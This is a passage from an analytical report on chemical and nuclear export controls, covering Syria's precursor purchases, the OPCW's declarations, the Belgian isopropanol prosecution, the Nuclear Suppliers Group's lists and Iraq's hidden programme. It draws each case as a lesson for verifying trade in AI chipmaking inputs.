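Comparing declarations over several years would help investigators rule out some innocent mismatches. Those caused by shipments that straddle the year's end cancel out when investigators add the two years together, and a typing error is unlikely to recur for the same chemical and the same pair of countries. Different national thresholds, however, produce a gap in the same direction every year, as a steady diversion would. Investigators could also set aside cases where reported imports exceed reported exports, because a government hiding its purchases would report fewer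 imports than its partners report in exports. If errors run equally in both directions, this would halve the list.

Information from another source that cast suspicion on a particular country would help more than any of these. Each discrepancy involves two states, so the 89 states in the 2023 figures had an average of about 13 each, though large traders surely had many more. An intelligence service could review a suspected country's discrepancies in a few weeks. The declarations can support or weaken an existing suspicion, but they are a poor source of new ones.

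None of this would find a buyer who declared a chemical correctly on arrival and diverted it afterwards, because the two reports would match.

### Reporting each shipment

Schedule 1 chemicals provide a small test of reporting each transfer separately, since both governments must notify the OPCW every time. Of the 71 transfers that states declared for 2020, 2021 and 2023, at least 69 had notifications from both sides. Seven of those 69 were missing from one state's yearly declaration. The governments therefore reported transfers more reliably when they happened than in their yearly declarations. These shipments are tiny and closely supervised, though, so reporting on bulk trade would probably be less reliable.

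Bulk trade would also produce far more reports. If the average Schedule 3 shipment weighed 20 tonnes, 2023 trade would have involved about 28,000 shipments. At the Schedule 1 failure rate, about 800 of them would lack a matching report, more than the present number of discrepancies. But each of the 800 would have a date, a seller and a buyer, so an official could often settle the discrepancy with one invoice.

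A shared identifier would remove many of the remaining errors. The exporter would give each shipment a number, and the importer would report the same number on arrival. Officials could then match a December departure with a January arrival, and a mixture would keep one name throughout its journey. They could also investigate a missing arrival within weeks, whereas at present a shipment sent in January need not appear in any declaration until almost 15 months later. Different national thresholds would still cause gaps unless governments agreed on common ones.

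According to the OPCW, its member states discussed a prototype in 2022 for tracking chemical transfers on a distributed ledger, a database that each participant keeps a copy of. The OPCW's list of topics for its 2024 consultations includes transfer discrepancies but not the ledger. Companies may object to any such system because it would show outsiders who their customers are.

This method would suit some chip inputs better than others. Lithography tools have serial numbers and sell in small quantities, so two governments could compare lists of individual machines and easily notice one missing from either list. Photoresists and many wet chemicals are mixtures that fabs buy repeatedly. Unless the drafters set common rules for concentration and quantity at the start, trade in them would probably produce the same kinds of mismatches as trade in Schedule 3 chemicals.

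## Syria's precursors from the 1980s to today

Comparing trade reports helps most when other evidence already points to a particular country, as it did for decades with Syria. The Syrian government bought precursors abroad, made nerve agents, joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and hid part of its programme from inspectors. Over the same period, exporting governments moved from no controls on these chemicals to licensing, and then to sanctions. The table lists the main episodes.

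| Episode | On a control list at the time? | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| British sales of precursors, 1983–86 | Not in 1983; Britain added them in 1985 and 1986 | Syria's 2013 declaration prompted a search of British files |
| British ventilation fans, 2003 | No | The same search |
| British fluoride licences, 2012 | Yes, on the Australia Group's list | The exporter applied for a licence |
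| Weapons and sites missing from Syria's 2013 declaration | The Convention required Syria to declare them | Questions from OPCW staff, then access and documents from a new government |
| Belgian isopropanol, 2014–16 | Only on the European Union's sanctions list for Syria | Customs checks after export; journalists used public trade data |
| Isopropanol sent through Switzerland, 2014 | On the EU list, but legal under Swiss law | Press reports and documents obtained by campaign groups |

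### British sales, 1983 to 1986

In July 2014 the British Foreign Secretary, William Hague, told Parliament in his *Statement on the Historical Role of UK Companies* that British companies had sold Syria several hundred tonnes of dimethyl phosphite in 1983, several hundred more in 1985, and several hundred tonnes of trimethyl phosphite in 1986. A smaller quantity of hydrogen fluoride, which chip factories also use, reached Syria through a third country that year. All three chemicals have civilian uses, for example in making plastics and medicines, but they are also sarin precursors. Hague judged it likely that Syria had used them to produce nerve agents.

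No British or international control covered these chemicals in the early 1980s. Britain began to control dimethyl phosphite in July 1985 and the other two in June 1986. Hague gave only the years of the shipments, so the later ones may have left shortly before the rules changed. For those eleven months, Britain controlled one phosphite but not the other, although both are precursors of the same two nerve agents. The 1986 order may have been unrelated to this gap, but a list offers little protection if it names only one of two goods that serve the same purpose. The drafters of a chip list would have to watch for substitutes among gases and resists.

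British officials seem to have known about the sales at the time or soon after, since Hague said that knowing about them had helped prompt the tighter controls. The judgement about what Syria did with the chemicals came much later. After joining the Convention, Syria gave the OPCW a confidential declaration naming the states where it had obtained supplies. Britain then reviewed its files and identified the exports, 28 to 31 years after they were made. Some of the companies no longer existed. A state that admits to a programme can expose its suppliers, but Syria's admission was useful partly because Britain had kept its records for three decades.

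Both phosphites are now in Schedule 3. Leaving sanctions aside, if a British firm sold Syria several hundred tonnes today, the Convention would require only that the two governments include the sale in their yearly totals. Any decision to stop it would come through export licensing, which uses a different list.

### The Australia Group

The use of chemical weapons in the Iran-Iraq War led a number of exporting governments to coordinate their controls through the Australia Group, which Britain joined as an original member in 1985. According to King's College London's *Syria's chemical weapons* (2013), the group's common lists cover precursors, equipment for making chemical and biological weapons, related software and technology, and disease agents. Members also share information about other countries' weapons programmes. The group has no legal power over its members, who put the lists into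 their own laws and decide on export applications themselves, as members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group do.

Under the group's guidelines, officials consider whether the stated use suits the buyer, whether the buyer has been refused before or has diverted earlier purchases, and what part any brokers play. They should refuse a licence if they judge that the goods are meant for a weapons programme or are at significant risk of diversion. They should also make sure that the buyer cannot resell the goods abroad without the supplier's consent or equivalent controls.

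These controls mattered because Syria depended on imports. According to leaked American diplomatic cables cited by King's College London, members of the group heard in 2006 that Syria could not make its own precursors, and at a 2008 meeting that it was seeking both precursors and the chemicals used to make them. In 2007 South Korea refused a licence for triethanolamine, the shampoo ingredient in Schedule 3. Swiss officials reportedly rejected 14 applications between 1998 and 2013 for equipment such as valves and a vacuum pump. The Syrian recipients in those cases represented bogus companies, at least one of which was linked to the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, the government body at the centre of the chemical weapons programme.

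King's College London concluded that the controls had constrained Syria's purchases but had not stopped it from building a varied arsenal. Syria's interest in earlier-stage chemicals is consistent with this, although it might also have preferred them for other reasons, such as price. Refusals cover only the attempts that officials recognised, and suppliers in countries outside the Australia Group, such as China, did not have to follow its guidelines.

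Unlisted goods were also a problem. In 2003 a British firm asked officials about exporting ventilation fans to Syria. The fans were not on any control list, but officials considered the order under the licensing procedures anyway and found insufficient grounds to refuse it. According to Hague, Syria appears to have diverted the fans to a chemical weapons facility. A catch-all control would probably not have changed the result, since officials had already looked for grounds to refuse.

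### The fluoride licences of 2012

In January 2012 Britain licensed exports of sodium fluoride and potassium fluoride to Syria. According to the UK government's *Statement on exports to Syria* (2013), the exporter and the receiving company had demonstrated a civilian use, finishing aluminium for showers and window frames. Both chemicals are on the Australia Group's list but in none of the Convention's Schedules, according to The Conversation's *Chemical weapons and trade*. A sale would therefore have needed a licence but would not have appeared in either country's yearly declaration of scheduled chemicals.

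Britain revoked the licences after new sanctions took effect on 17 June 2012. The exporter had been permitted to ship for about five months, but the chemicals never left for Syria. The government said this showed that the system worked, which is a generous reading. The list brought the order to an official's attention, but the official approved it. Britain revoked the licences because the rules for Syria as a whole had changed, and the government did not mention any new information about the buyer.

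The stated use may have been true. Officials can check whether a purchase makes sense for an aluminium finisher, but they are much less able to check where the chemicals go after delivery, especially in a country heading into civil war. The Conversation proposed that the Australia Group explicitly require closer scrutiny of sales to firms in countries at war. For chip inputs, even checking whether the stated use is plausible would be less effective, because an honest fab and a hidden one would give the same use for a photoresist.

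### Syria's declaration

In August 2013 a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people, according to American intelligence. Bashar al-Assad's government denied responsibility. Under pressure from Russia and the United States and the threat of air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that September (Infobae, *Siria comenzó a destruir armas químicas del régimen de Bashar al Asad*, 2026). It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals (Arab News, *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*) and 26 locations (Associated Press, *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). Other countries helped destroy the chemicals, and Britain agreed to take 150 tonnes of precursors and 50 tonnes of industrial chemicals.

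In 2014 OPCW staff known as the Declaration Assessment Team began checking whether the declaration was complete. The team raised each gap or inconsistency with Syria as an "outstanding issue" and closed it only when it had enough information. By the end of 2024 Syria had submitted 20 amendments, according to the OPCW. They added:

- one chemical weapons production facility;
- four research and development facilities;
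- activities involving six chemical warfare agents;
- a substantial amount of munitions.

By then the team had raised 26 issues and resolved seven. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria had either not declared or not accounted for. Syria could have overlooked a few items in a hurried declaration, but it is much less likely to have overlooked a production facility and six agents.

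In 2016 the OPCW's Executive Council ordered inspections twice a year at two sites of the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, with full access to every room and with sampling, which inspectors rarely do at ordinary chemical plants. In November 2018 they detected a Schedule 2 chemical at one of the sites. Six years and eight rounds of inspections later, Syria still had not given them enough technical information to resolve the issue. Another dual-use chemical, found in 2022, also remained unexplained. Sampling could show that a chemical had been in a building, but inspectors needed Syrian records or witnesses to learn what it was for.

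Syria could also slow the work by withholding cooperation. The team's formal consultations with the Syrian authorities stopped for more than two and a half years before resuming in October 2023, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, in Briefing, Told 'Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies' Persist*. In 2021, after the OPCW found that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine, member states suspended Syria's right to vote. In November 2023, ten years after Syria joined, they urged all states to prevent transfers to it of precursors and dual-use equipment, although membership normally makes it easier for a country to buy scheduled chemicals.

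### What inspectors found after December 2024

Assad fled Syria on 8 December 2024, and the new government agreed to help the OPCW, whose teams began visiting sites in March 2025. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (May 2026) reports that, in addition to the 26 declared locations, the OPCW had information that more than 100 others might have been involved in the programme. Its teams had visited more than 20 locations, collected 19 samples and interviewed former weapons experts. Syria may have been required to declare at least four of the locations they visited. At that pace, visiting every suspected location once would take five years or more.

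Some of the samples came from decaying barrels that inspectors found buried. Laboratories found a chemical warfare agent in the first batch and another agent in the second. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location that the OPCW already knew about, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Once a hidden site is known, somebody must therefore guard it until inspectors can remove or destroy what is there.

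The largest discovery came in May 2026, when a team visited undeclared locations in the northern coastal and central areas. The team found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. UN News' *Syria* reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. In June the government corrected the declaration it had inherited, adding a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions. Infobae also lists a nerve agent precursor among the newly declared items.

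In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under their supervision since 2014. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* notes that the bombs were unfilled, so destroying them removed a means of delivery but no chemical agent. The article also reports that 19 issues remained open and that the OPCW still did not consider the declaration complete. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a report by Syria's state news agency, says that in early November a team found what it believed to be equipment for producing or using chemical weapons.

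Russia argued in the Security Council in 2023 that Syria had met all its obligations. After the May discovery, Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame. Investigators may still have to establish who made and stored each item, but that uncertainty does not explain why dozens of munitions were missing from Syria's declaration.

The OPCW's staff had been right for a decade that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but they could not establish what was missing until a government with no interest in protecting the old programme opened the sites and handed over its papers. It had provided more than 100,000 documents by October 2026. Similarly, inspectors under a chip agreement might be confident for years that a country was buying more than its declared fabs needed, but still be unable to find out where the excess had gone.

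### Isopropanol from Belgium

Isopropanol, or rubbing alcohol, is a common solvent and disinfectant that can also be used to make sarin. Neither the Convention's Schedules nor the Australia Group's lists include it, but the European Union requires a licence to export it to Syria at a concentration of 95% or higher. Bellingcat's *Belgium Illegally Shipped 96 Tonnes of Sarin Precursor to Syria* dates this rule to 2013, while TRIAL International's *German and Belgian authorities react to new findings on chemicals' exports* (2019) dates it to 2012. Either date is before the first shipment in the Belgian case.

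Between May 2014 and December 2016, three Belgian companies (a chemical wholesaler, a customs agent and a logistics firm) exported 96 tonnes of isopropanol to Syria and 69 tonnes to Lebanon without licences. The charges against them covered 24 shipments, which also included more than 300 tonnes of other solvents.

Bellingcat's *Methodology* (2018) explains how journalists traced the sales. After a sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, researchers at Syrian Archive, a group that preserves evidence from the war, searched UN Comtrade, a public database of trade statistics from more than 170 countries. They looked for exports to Syria under the customs code that covers isopropanol and found that Belgium was the only EU country still reporting any.

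That alone did not prove a breach, because the same code covers propanol, which needed no licence. The United Nations statistics office confirmed that it could not separate the two. The researchers then worked with Knack, a Belgian magazine, to look for licences, which Belgium's three regions issue separately. Brussels and Wallonia said in reply to information requests that nobody had applied for one, and Flanders publishes its decisions. Belgian customs eventually confirmed the shipments. The investigation took about a year.

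This check produced far fewer false leads than comparing import and export declarations does. The journalists compared exports with licences, and because hardly any EU firm was lawfully exporting isopropanol to Syria, they had only one country to investigate. The comparison also did not depend on the importing government's honesty. A similar check could work for chip inputs sent to countries where lawful sales should be close to zero, but would be much less useful for a country with many legitimate fabs.

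The journalists made the case public in April 2018, but customs officials may have noticed it first. They had already investigated, offered the wholesaler a settlement and begun a prosecution when it did not accept. However, it was only after the goods had left that they established the licences were missing. A finance ministry spokeswoman said the firms had not listed isopropanol on the shipping documents, according to The New Arab's *Belgian firms face prosecution over chemical exports Syria*. The firms said they had acted in good faith and had been selling to private companies in Syria for more than a decade. They also said customs inspected every export to Syria, never refused one, and kept an out-of-date guide to the rules.

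In February 2019 an Antwerp court convicted all three companies. According to *Belgium* (2019), a note by the law firm Duane Morris, the fines came to roughly €920,000, of which about €200,000 was not suspended. The customs agent, which had gone bankrupt in 2017, received the largest fine. One manager received a four-month suspended sentence, and another twelve months in custody.

The convictions were for breaking export rules, and nobody showed that the isopropanol had gone into a weapon. Belgian customs said it knew of no use other than in the paint industry. However, the OPCW found that the sarin used at Khan Shaykhun was made with isopropanol, and the French foreign ministry reported that Syria had been trying to buy dozens of tonnes of it since 2014.

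Perfect enforcement in Belgium would have removed less than a tenth of the propanol and isopropanol that countries reported exporting to Syria from 2014 to 2017. These exports totaled about 1,280 tonnes, more than half of it from the United Arab Emirates and Lebanon, which EU sanctions did not bind.

EU goods could also reach Syria through a country bordering the EU. In 2014 a Swiss company supplied a Syrian drug maker with five tonnes of German isopropanol and 280 kilograms of Belgian diethylamine, a precursor of the nerve agent VX. TRIAL International, a legal campaign group, and two partner organisations obtained documents showing the chemicals' origin. German authorities said they had never licensed isopropanol exports to Syria, and Flemish authorities had received no application for the diethylamine. EU law covered both direct and indirect exports, but Swiss officials said the isopropanol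 shipment was legal under Swiss law. A list of chip inputs could have the same gap if a transit country did not adopt it.

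## The Nuclear Suppliers Group's two lists

The Swiss sale of isopropanol to Syria was legal because Switzerland had not adopted a rule that bound its neighbours. The governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group try to prevent such gaps by adopting the same lists and conditions of sale. They have no treaty, and their guidelines have no legal force in a country until its government writes them into law. According to the *NSG FAQ*, the group calls them "participating governments" rather than "members".

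The group has no secretariat and no budget. Japan's mission in Vienna keeps the records, the United States runs the system for exchanging information, and Germany hosts the website. Governments make every decision by consensus, so any one of the 48 can block a change to the lists. Each government licenses its own exports, and the others cannot veto a sale.

The participants include the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Germany and China, so the countries that make most chipmaking tools already belong to the same export control body. Taiwan does not take part. A chip group with the same participants could use licensing offices that already work together, but any participant, including China, could block a new list entry.

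In 1974 India tested a nuclear device, showing that a buyer could misuse technology sold for peaceful purposes. The group first met in London a year later, and its governments published the guidelines for the Trigger List in 1978. The guidelines stayed in place, but the group held no regular meetings until 1991, when it became active again after Iraq's secret weapons programme came to light.

### What puts an item on the Trigger List

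The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows its parties to supply certain equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state (any state except the five that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers) only if the nuclear material involved is under safeguards. The rule covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing special fissionable material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. The treaty does not define "especially designed or prepared", so suppliers met to agree on a meaning and reached consensus in 1972. Their group became known as the Zangger Committee, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the committee's list.

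The test depends on what the maker built the item for. Few innocent buyers want equipment designed for a nuclear plant, so officials can impose strict conditions without disturbing much other trade. The weakness is that a similar machine built for another industry falls outside the list. The group treats the entries as examples, so officials may judge that an item meets the test even if no entry describes it exactly.

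Some materials are Trigger List items only because of their intended use. Under the UK government's guidance *Exporting items on the 'Trigger List'*, updated in September 2025, nuclear-grade graphite is covered only if the buyer will use it in a reactor. A list of chip inputs could cover wafers or gases in the same way, but the licensing office would then depend on the buyer's account of the use.

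### From application to licence

A British firm that wants to sell nuclear-grade graphite to a research reactor abroad must submit an application that describes the use in full, names a contact at the reactor and states where the graphite came from. The firm must also warn the contact that officials in the buyer's country may ask about the purchase.

The British government then asks the buyer's government for formal assurances on four points:

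- nobody will use the item in a nuclear weapon;
- nuclear material in the country has proper physical protection;
- the material is under a safeguards agreement, with a backup if that agreement ends;
- nobody will re-export the item or its products without British consent.

The request names the exporter and recipient and describes the goods. Some governments pass it to their nuclear regulator or question the buyer before they answer. The British guidance tells most exporters to allow four months, and a small fraction of cases take more than a year.

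Because of this step, a second government learns who the buyer is before the goods leave. A company hiding a project from its government would risk exposure. A government buying for its own secret project could give the assurance itself, so the other conditions matter more in that case.

The most demanding condition in the guidelines, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), is that a non-nuclear-weapon state should receive Trigger List items only if it has accepted safeguards on all nuclear material in its current and future peaceful activities. The group adopted this rule in 1992, exempting contracts signed by 3 April of that year, and still allows exceptional sales that are essential to the safety of an existing plant. If the IAEA can no longer apply safeguards, the supplier and the buyer's government should agree on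 other checks. If the government refuses them, it should let the supplier take the goods back.

Chip exporters could copy this condition more easily than most of the nuclear rules. They could agree to sell lithography tools only to countries that had opened all their fabs to inspection, which would give buyers a reason to accept inspectors. The incentive would last only as long as buyers had no other source. It would be strong for EUV tools and weaker for etching tools, which Chinese firms increasingly make.

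Anyone who receives the goods second-hand must give the same assurances as the first buyer. The original supplier must also consent to any resale of the most sensitive items, such as enrichment equipment and heavy water, and to any resale by a state that does not itself insist on full safeguards. British officials ask for the country of origin because they may need that country's consent too, even for goods that a British firm made from imported Trigger List parts.

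Suppliers apply extra caution to plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, because either could produce material for a bomb. The *NSG Part 1 Guidelines* (2023) still require the buyer's government to have an agreement with the supplier on peaceful use and lasting safeguards, and to have reported to the United Nations Security Council that it runs effective export controls. Under the 2016 text, suppliers of an enrichment plant should also seek a binding promise that nobody will use the plant to enrich uranium above 20%, and should provide established technology, as far as possible, in a form that the buyer cannot replicate. Exporters already sell lithography machines in roughly this way, because chipmakers buy tools rather than designs for tools.

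Under the Non-Proliferation Principle, which the group adopted in 1994, a government should authorise a sale only when it is satisfied that the sale would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, even if the buyer is a treaty member and meets every other condition. The principle covers "rare but important cases" in which a state may not keep to its obligations, according to the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), which reproduces the group's account of itself.

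### How items reach the Dual-Use List

The test of purpose would not work for the industrial goods on the Dual-Use List. The list's six categories are industrial equipment, materials, equipment for separating uranium isotopes, equipment for heavy water plants, test and measurement equipment for developing nuclear explosives, and components for nuclear explosives. The first version, in 1992, had about 65 items, according to *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*, a guide from VERTIC, a treaty verification organisation in London.

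An item must be "significant", meaning that it could make a real contribution to a weapons programme, and "controllable". Before adding an item, governments ask whether states seeking weapons have tried to buy it and whether controlling it would be practical and useful. They consider how many firms make it, how widely other industries use it and what quantities a programme would need. They also ask whether to control other technical routes to the same end. British officials neglected this in 1985, when they controlled only one of two similar precursors.

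A chip input would not qualify for such a list just because it is essential to a fab. EUV photoresists would probably pass both tests, bulk nitrogen would fail the second, and silicon wafers would be a hard case.

The group calls the Dual-Use List definitive, unlike the illustrative Trigger List. Each entry describes an item by measurable properties, such as size, precision or operating temperature, so an exporter can usually tell from a data sheet whether a product needs a licence. The drawback is that the list omits products just outside these limits.

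### A tube with two cut-offs

One entry covers tubes made of composite materials. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it in a thin-walled tube called a rotor, which can be made of composites. Industry also uses composite tubes for other purposes, so the entry needs limits that restrict it to tubes suited to centrifuges.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has published its reasons for two changes to these limits. The first raised the entry's maximum diameter to match the Trigger List's entries for centrifuges, where governments had raised the maximum from 400 to 650 millimetres during a review of both lists from 2010 to 2013. This brought in more goods that could become rotors. The second change added a maximum wall thickness of 12 millimetres, which released thick-walled tubes that could not become rotors.

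The explanation also refers to decisions made in 2022, so the tube entry was updated at least nine years after the centrifuge entries. In the meantime, the two lists were inconsistent about how wide a centrifuge could be. Whenever drafters of a chip list changed the limit for a machine, they would likewise have to change the entries for its parts and materials.

Other revisions have corrected limits that no longer fitted the technology. Turboexpanders are machines that cool gas by expanding it. In 2025 governments lowered the outlet temperatures in the entry for these machines to match the temperatures at which they run, according to slides the Nuclear Suppliers Group presented in May 2026. In 2019 governments replaced an outdated unit of mass in the entry for mass spectrometers, partly to remove a possible legal loophole.

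General notes apply to every entry. An item is on the list whether it is new or second-hand, which would matter for chipmaking tools because fabs resell them. A licence for a machine also covers the minimum software and know-how needed to install, run and repair it. Under the notes in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), each government should prevent buyers from defeating the controls by importing component parts, but governments were still looking for "a workable definition" of the term. A fab buys parts throughout its life, so a chip list would need that definition from the start.

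### What the buyer of a dual-use item signs

The assurance that accompanies an end-use statement rules out both work on nuclear explosives and fuel-cycle activity outside safeguards. The second category includes researching, building or running a reactor or enrichment plant that nobody is obliged to place under safeguards. A buyer who sent a machine tool to a hidden enrichment plant would break the assurance even if no work on a bomb had begun.

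The guidelines do not specify who must give the assurance, nor do they require the supplier to visit the site afterwards. Officials can compensate by examining the buyer's record. Like officials in the Australia Group, they should consider past refusals and diversions. They should also consider whether the recipient has bought goods secretly or illegally and whether its country can control its own exports. Treaty membership is one factor in this assessment, whereas Trigger List exports require safeguards across the whole country.

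### Refusals and unlisted goods

A refusal by one government would achieve little if a competitor abroad then made the sale. Since 1992, a government that refuses a dual-use export has notified the group's other members, which should not approve such a transfer without first consulting that government. They can still approve the sale afterwards. Suppliers should also show particular restraint in Trigger List exports to a country where firms are the subject of active refusal notices from more than one government.

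The group publishes very little about this exchange. It says that refusals are rare, but it gives no yearly totals and names no buyers or goods. Outsiders cannot tell how often a second government, after consulting the first, refused a sale or went ahead with it. The group keeps its meetings confidential to allow frank discussion, and publishing refusals would also show buyers which purchases had raised suspicion.

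For investigators, a shared refusal is probably more useful than a transfer discrepancy. Most discrepancies come from paperwork, while a refusal means an official examined a particular buyer and found a reason to say no. If a front company failed to buy a deposition tool in the Netherlands and then tried in Japan, the second application would give investigators a strong clue before the tool was delivered.

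The catch-all rule that the group adopted in 2004 is narrower than the principle behind the list. It covers unlisted goods meant for a nuclear explosive activity but, unlike the principle, does not mention fuel-cycle plants outside safeguards. A government may go further under its own law. Information sharing is also weaker than for listed goods, because the guidelines only encourage governments to tell each other about exports they refuse under the catch-all rule. A similar rule for chips would need to define the forbidden end use broadly enough to include an undeclared fab, whatever kind of chip it planned to make.

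### Export reports to the Agency

Nuclear exporters review each sale before it happens, while members of the Chemical Weapons Convention mostly count their sales afterwards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no procedure for matching exports against imports, so it has no equivalent of the OPCW's yearly count of discrepancies.

The closest nuclear equivalent is in the Additional Protocol, which states can add to their safeguards agreements to give the Agency more information and wider access. Under the model text, which the Agency's board approved in 1997, an exporting state must report each shipment of equipment and non-nuclear material listed in an annex based on the Trigger List. The report gives the item, quantity, date and intended place of use, and is due within 60 days of the end of each quarter. The importing state has to confirm a shipment only if the Agency asks.

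A pump shipped on 10 January 2026 would therefore appear in a report by 30 May, while a chemical shipped that day would be included in a national total due at the end of March 2027. The nuclear report also gives a location, which the Agency can compare with the importing state's declared sites. If the address belongs to no declared site, inspectors know which shipment to ask about and which building to ask to see. The same comparison would suit chipmaking tools, since an exporter could report each machine's address and an international body could check it against a register of fabs.

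States without an Additional Protocol have no duty to file these reports. The annex does not change automatically when the group revises the Trigger List, and it omits the Dual-Use List, so an exporter of composite tubes would report nothing to the Agency. The Agency keeps the reports confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how often exporters' and importers' accounts disagree.

| | Trigger List | Dual-Use List | Schedule 3 chemicals |
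|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the undertaking | Buyer's government | End-user for the uses and locations; guidelines leave open who gives the assurance | Buyer's government, only for sales outside the Convention |
| Condition on the buyer's country | Safeguards on all nuclear material | Safeguards and treaty membership are factors to weigh | None for member states |
| Decision before each sale | Yes | Yes | Not under the Convention |
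| Report to an international body | Each shipment, if the exporter has an Additional Protocol | None | Yearly national totals from both sides |

### A suppliers' cartel?

Governments outside the group have complained that it makes rules for them without their participation, meets in secret and denies them the benefits of nuclear technology. The group acknowledges the first two concerns but rejects the third, replying that it has no mechanism for limiting supply, that refusals are rare, and that most participants are importers who must give the same assurances as everyone else. In a 2026 statement, its Argentine chair said the group offers governments and industry "a framework of predictability and confidence".

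The word "cartel" does not fit well, since the group sets neither prices nor quotas. The complaint about rule-making is harder to answer, because only participants make decisions. The group publishes those decisions and holds seminars for outsiders, including one for African governments in 2025. A government outside the group may announce that it will follow the guidelines, but this gives it no rights in the group, and the group does not verify that it does so. Chip exporters would probably face a stronger version of this complaint, because several countries that sell the tools are also competing to build the most capable AI systems.

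### The exception for India

India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and has not placed all its nuclear facilities under safeguards, so the 1992 rule barred new sales of Trigger List items to it. In September 2008 the group agreed to allow sales from both lists for India's safeguarded civil facilities. India had promised to separate its civil facilities from its military ones, accept an Additional Protocol, tighten its export controls and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. Participants notify the group of the Trigger List sales to India that they approve.

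Opponents can argue that the group weakened other states' incentive to accept full safeguards by waiving its strongest condition for India, whose test had led to the group's creation. Supporters can reply that India would have kept its weapons anyway and that the arrangement put more of its civil programme under inspection. Both may be right. The limits on where India may use the goods are real, but supplies for civil reactors could also free more of its own resources for military use.

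Pakistan, which had also tested nuclear weapons outside the treaty, received no such exception. In May 2016 the two countries notified the Agency, nine days apart, that they would follow the group's guidelines, according to the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export*. Neither is listed among the 48 participants. If exporters of chipmaking tools made inspection a condition of sale, a large market or an important ally might seek a similar exception, which a group that sets its rules by consensus could grant if all its members agreed.

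### The pace of change

Reaching agreement among the 48 governments accounts for only part of the delay. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines*, the group announces changes after each yearly meeting but treats them as preliminary, and sends them to the Agency for official publication every three years. Each government chooses whether to act on the announcement or wait for the publication, so a product can need a licence in one country but not in another.

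The United States has taken years to adopt some changes that the group had already agreed. In August 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) amended its rules to reflect understandings that the group had reached in June 2005, along with several later ones. Another American rule took effect on 18 August 2023, according to Mondaq's *BIS Promulgates CCL Changes Based on Nuclear Supplier Group Commitments*. It adopted changes from the meetings of June 2019 and June 2022, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Regulations Revised to Reflect Nuclear Group Changes* explains.

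The group is still much faster to update its lists than the Chemical Weapons Convention's members, who have changed the Schedules only once. Its review from 2010 to 2013 alone produced 54 amendments, and technical experts now meet twice a year to keep the lists current. A chip list would need updating at least as quickly, and every exporting country would need to apply each change on the same date.

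## What the nuclear lists missed in Iraq and the Khan network

Iraq was the treaty member whose purchases of unlisted industrial goods led to the Dual-Use List. It had accepted safeguards and passed its inspections while running a secret weapons programme. Governments widened the rules again in 2004, months after the exposure of a network, run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, that had sold uranium enrichment equipment to several countries.

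### Undeclared buildings at an inspected site

Before 1991, the Agency's inspectors checked the nuclear material that governments had declared. In Iraq they visited the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, while most of the secret work went on in other buildings there. *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004), written by the head of the Agency's Iraq office, reports that the programme went undetected for a decade.

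*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) collects experts' explanations of why negotiators accepted this gap in the rules. The negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find and report any secret plant, and they thought few states could build every stage of nuclear production on their own. They also had no good way to search for hidden sites, and governments would not have accepted inspectors who could go anywhere. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly argue that nobody could build a fab covertly today. The nuclear negotiators may have been right when they wrote their rules, but the rules stayed the same as the technology spread.

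According to a history in the *NPT Briefing Book* (2010), compiled by the research centres MCIS and CNS, the Zangger Committee added detail to the Trigger List on centrifuges in 1984, on plants that reprocess used fuel in 1985 and on gaseous diffusion, another way to enrich uranium, in February 1990. Iraq put much of its effort into another enrichment method, electromagnetic separation. The United States had used it in the 1940s and then largely given it up, which may be why none of these updates dealt with it. Similarly, a chip list that covered only the most advanced technology could miss a hidden fab that used an older process.

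### What inspectors found after the war

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered the Agency to find and remove Iraq's nuclear programme and allowed 45 days for the removal. The work took until early 1994. The Agency began with a team of three professionals, who borrowed inspectors from other departments and experts from member governments.

Iraq at first tried to hide as much of its nuclear programme as it could. In June 1991 its military authorities turned inspectors away from some sites, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1992). Inspectors responded with unannounced visits and wiped surfaces to check for traces of nuclear material. By that summer Iraq had admitted to parts of the programme. The inspectors found the magnets and a large complex that Iraq had planned for enrichment.

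They also seized a large cache of Iraqi documents that autumn. The Agency's later conclusions rested heavily on these documents, inspections, and information from suppliers and governments, according to the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions 687, 707 and 715* (1995). The suppliers' information therefore helped explain a programme that inspectors already knew about.

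A project to enrich uranium with lasers stayed hidden for longer. In October 1991 a senior Iraqi official denied in writing that it had ever existed. Inspectors found this hard to believe but had no evidence to pursue. In May 1994 several governments sent the Agency information about the project, and staff then found matching Iraqi work on laser components in their own databases. After a five-day investigation by a team that included five laser specialists, Iraq acknowledged that it had started the project in 1981. The Agency already had some of the relevant records, but staff did not see what they meant until the governments told them what to look for.

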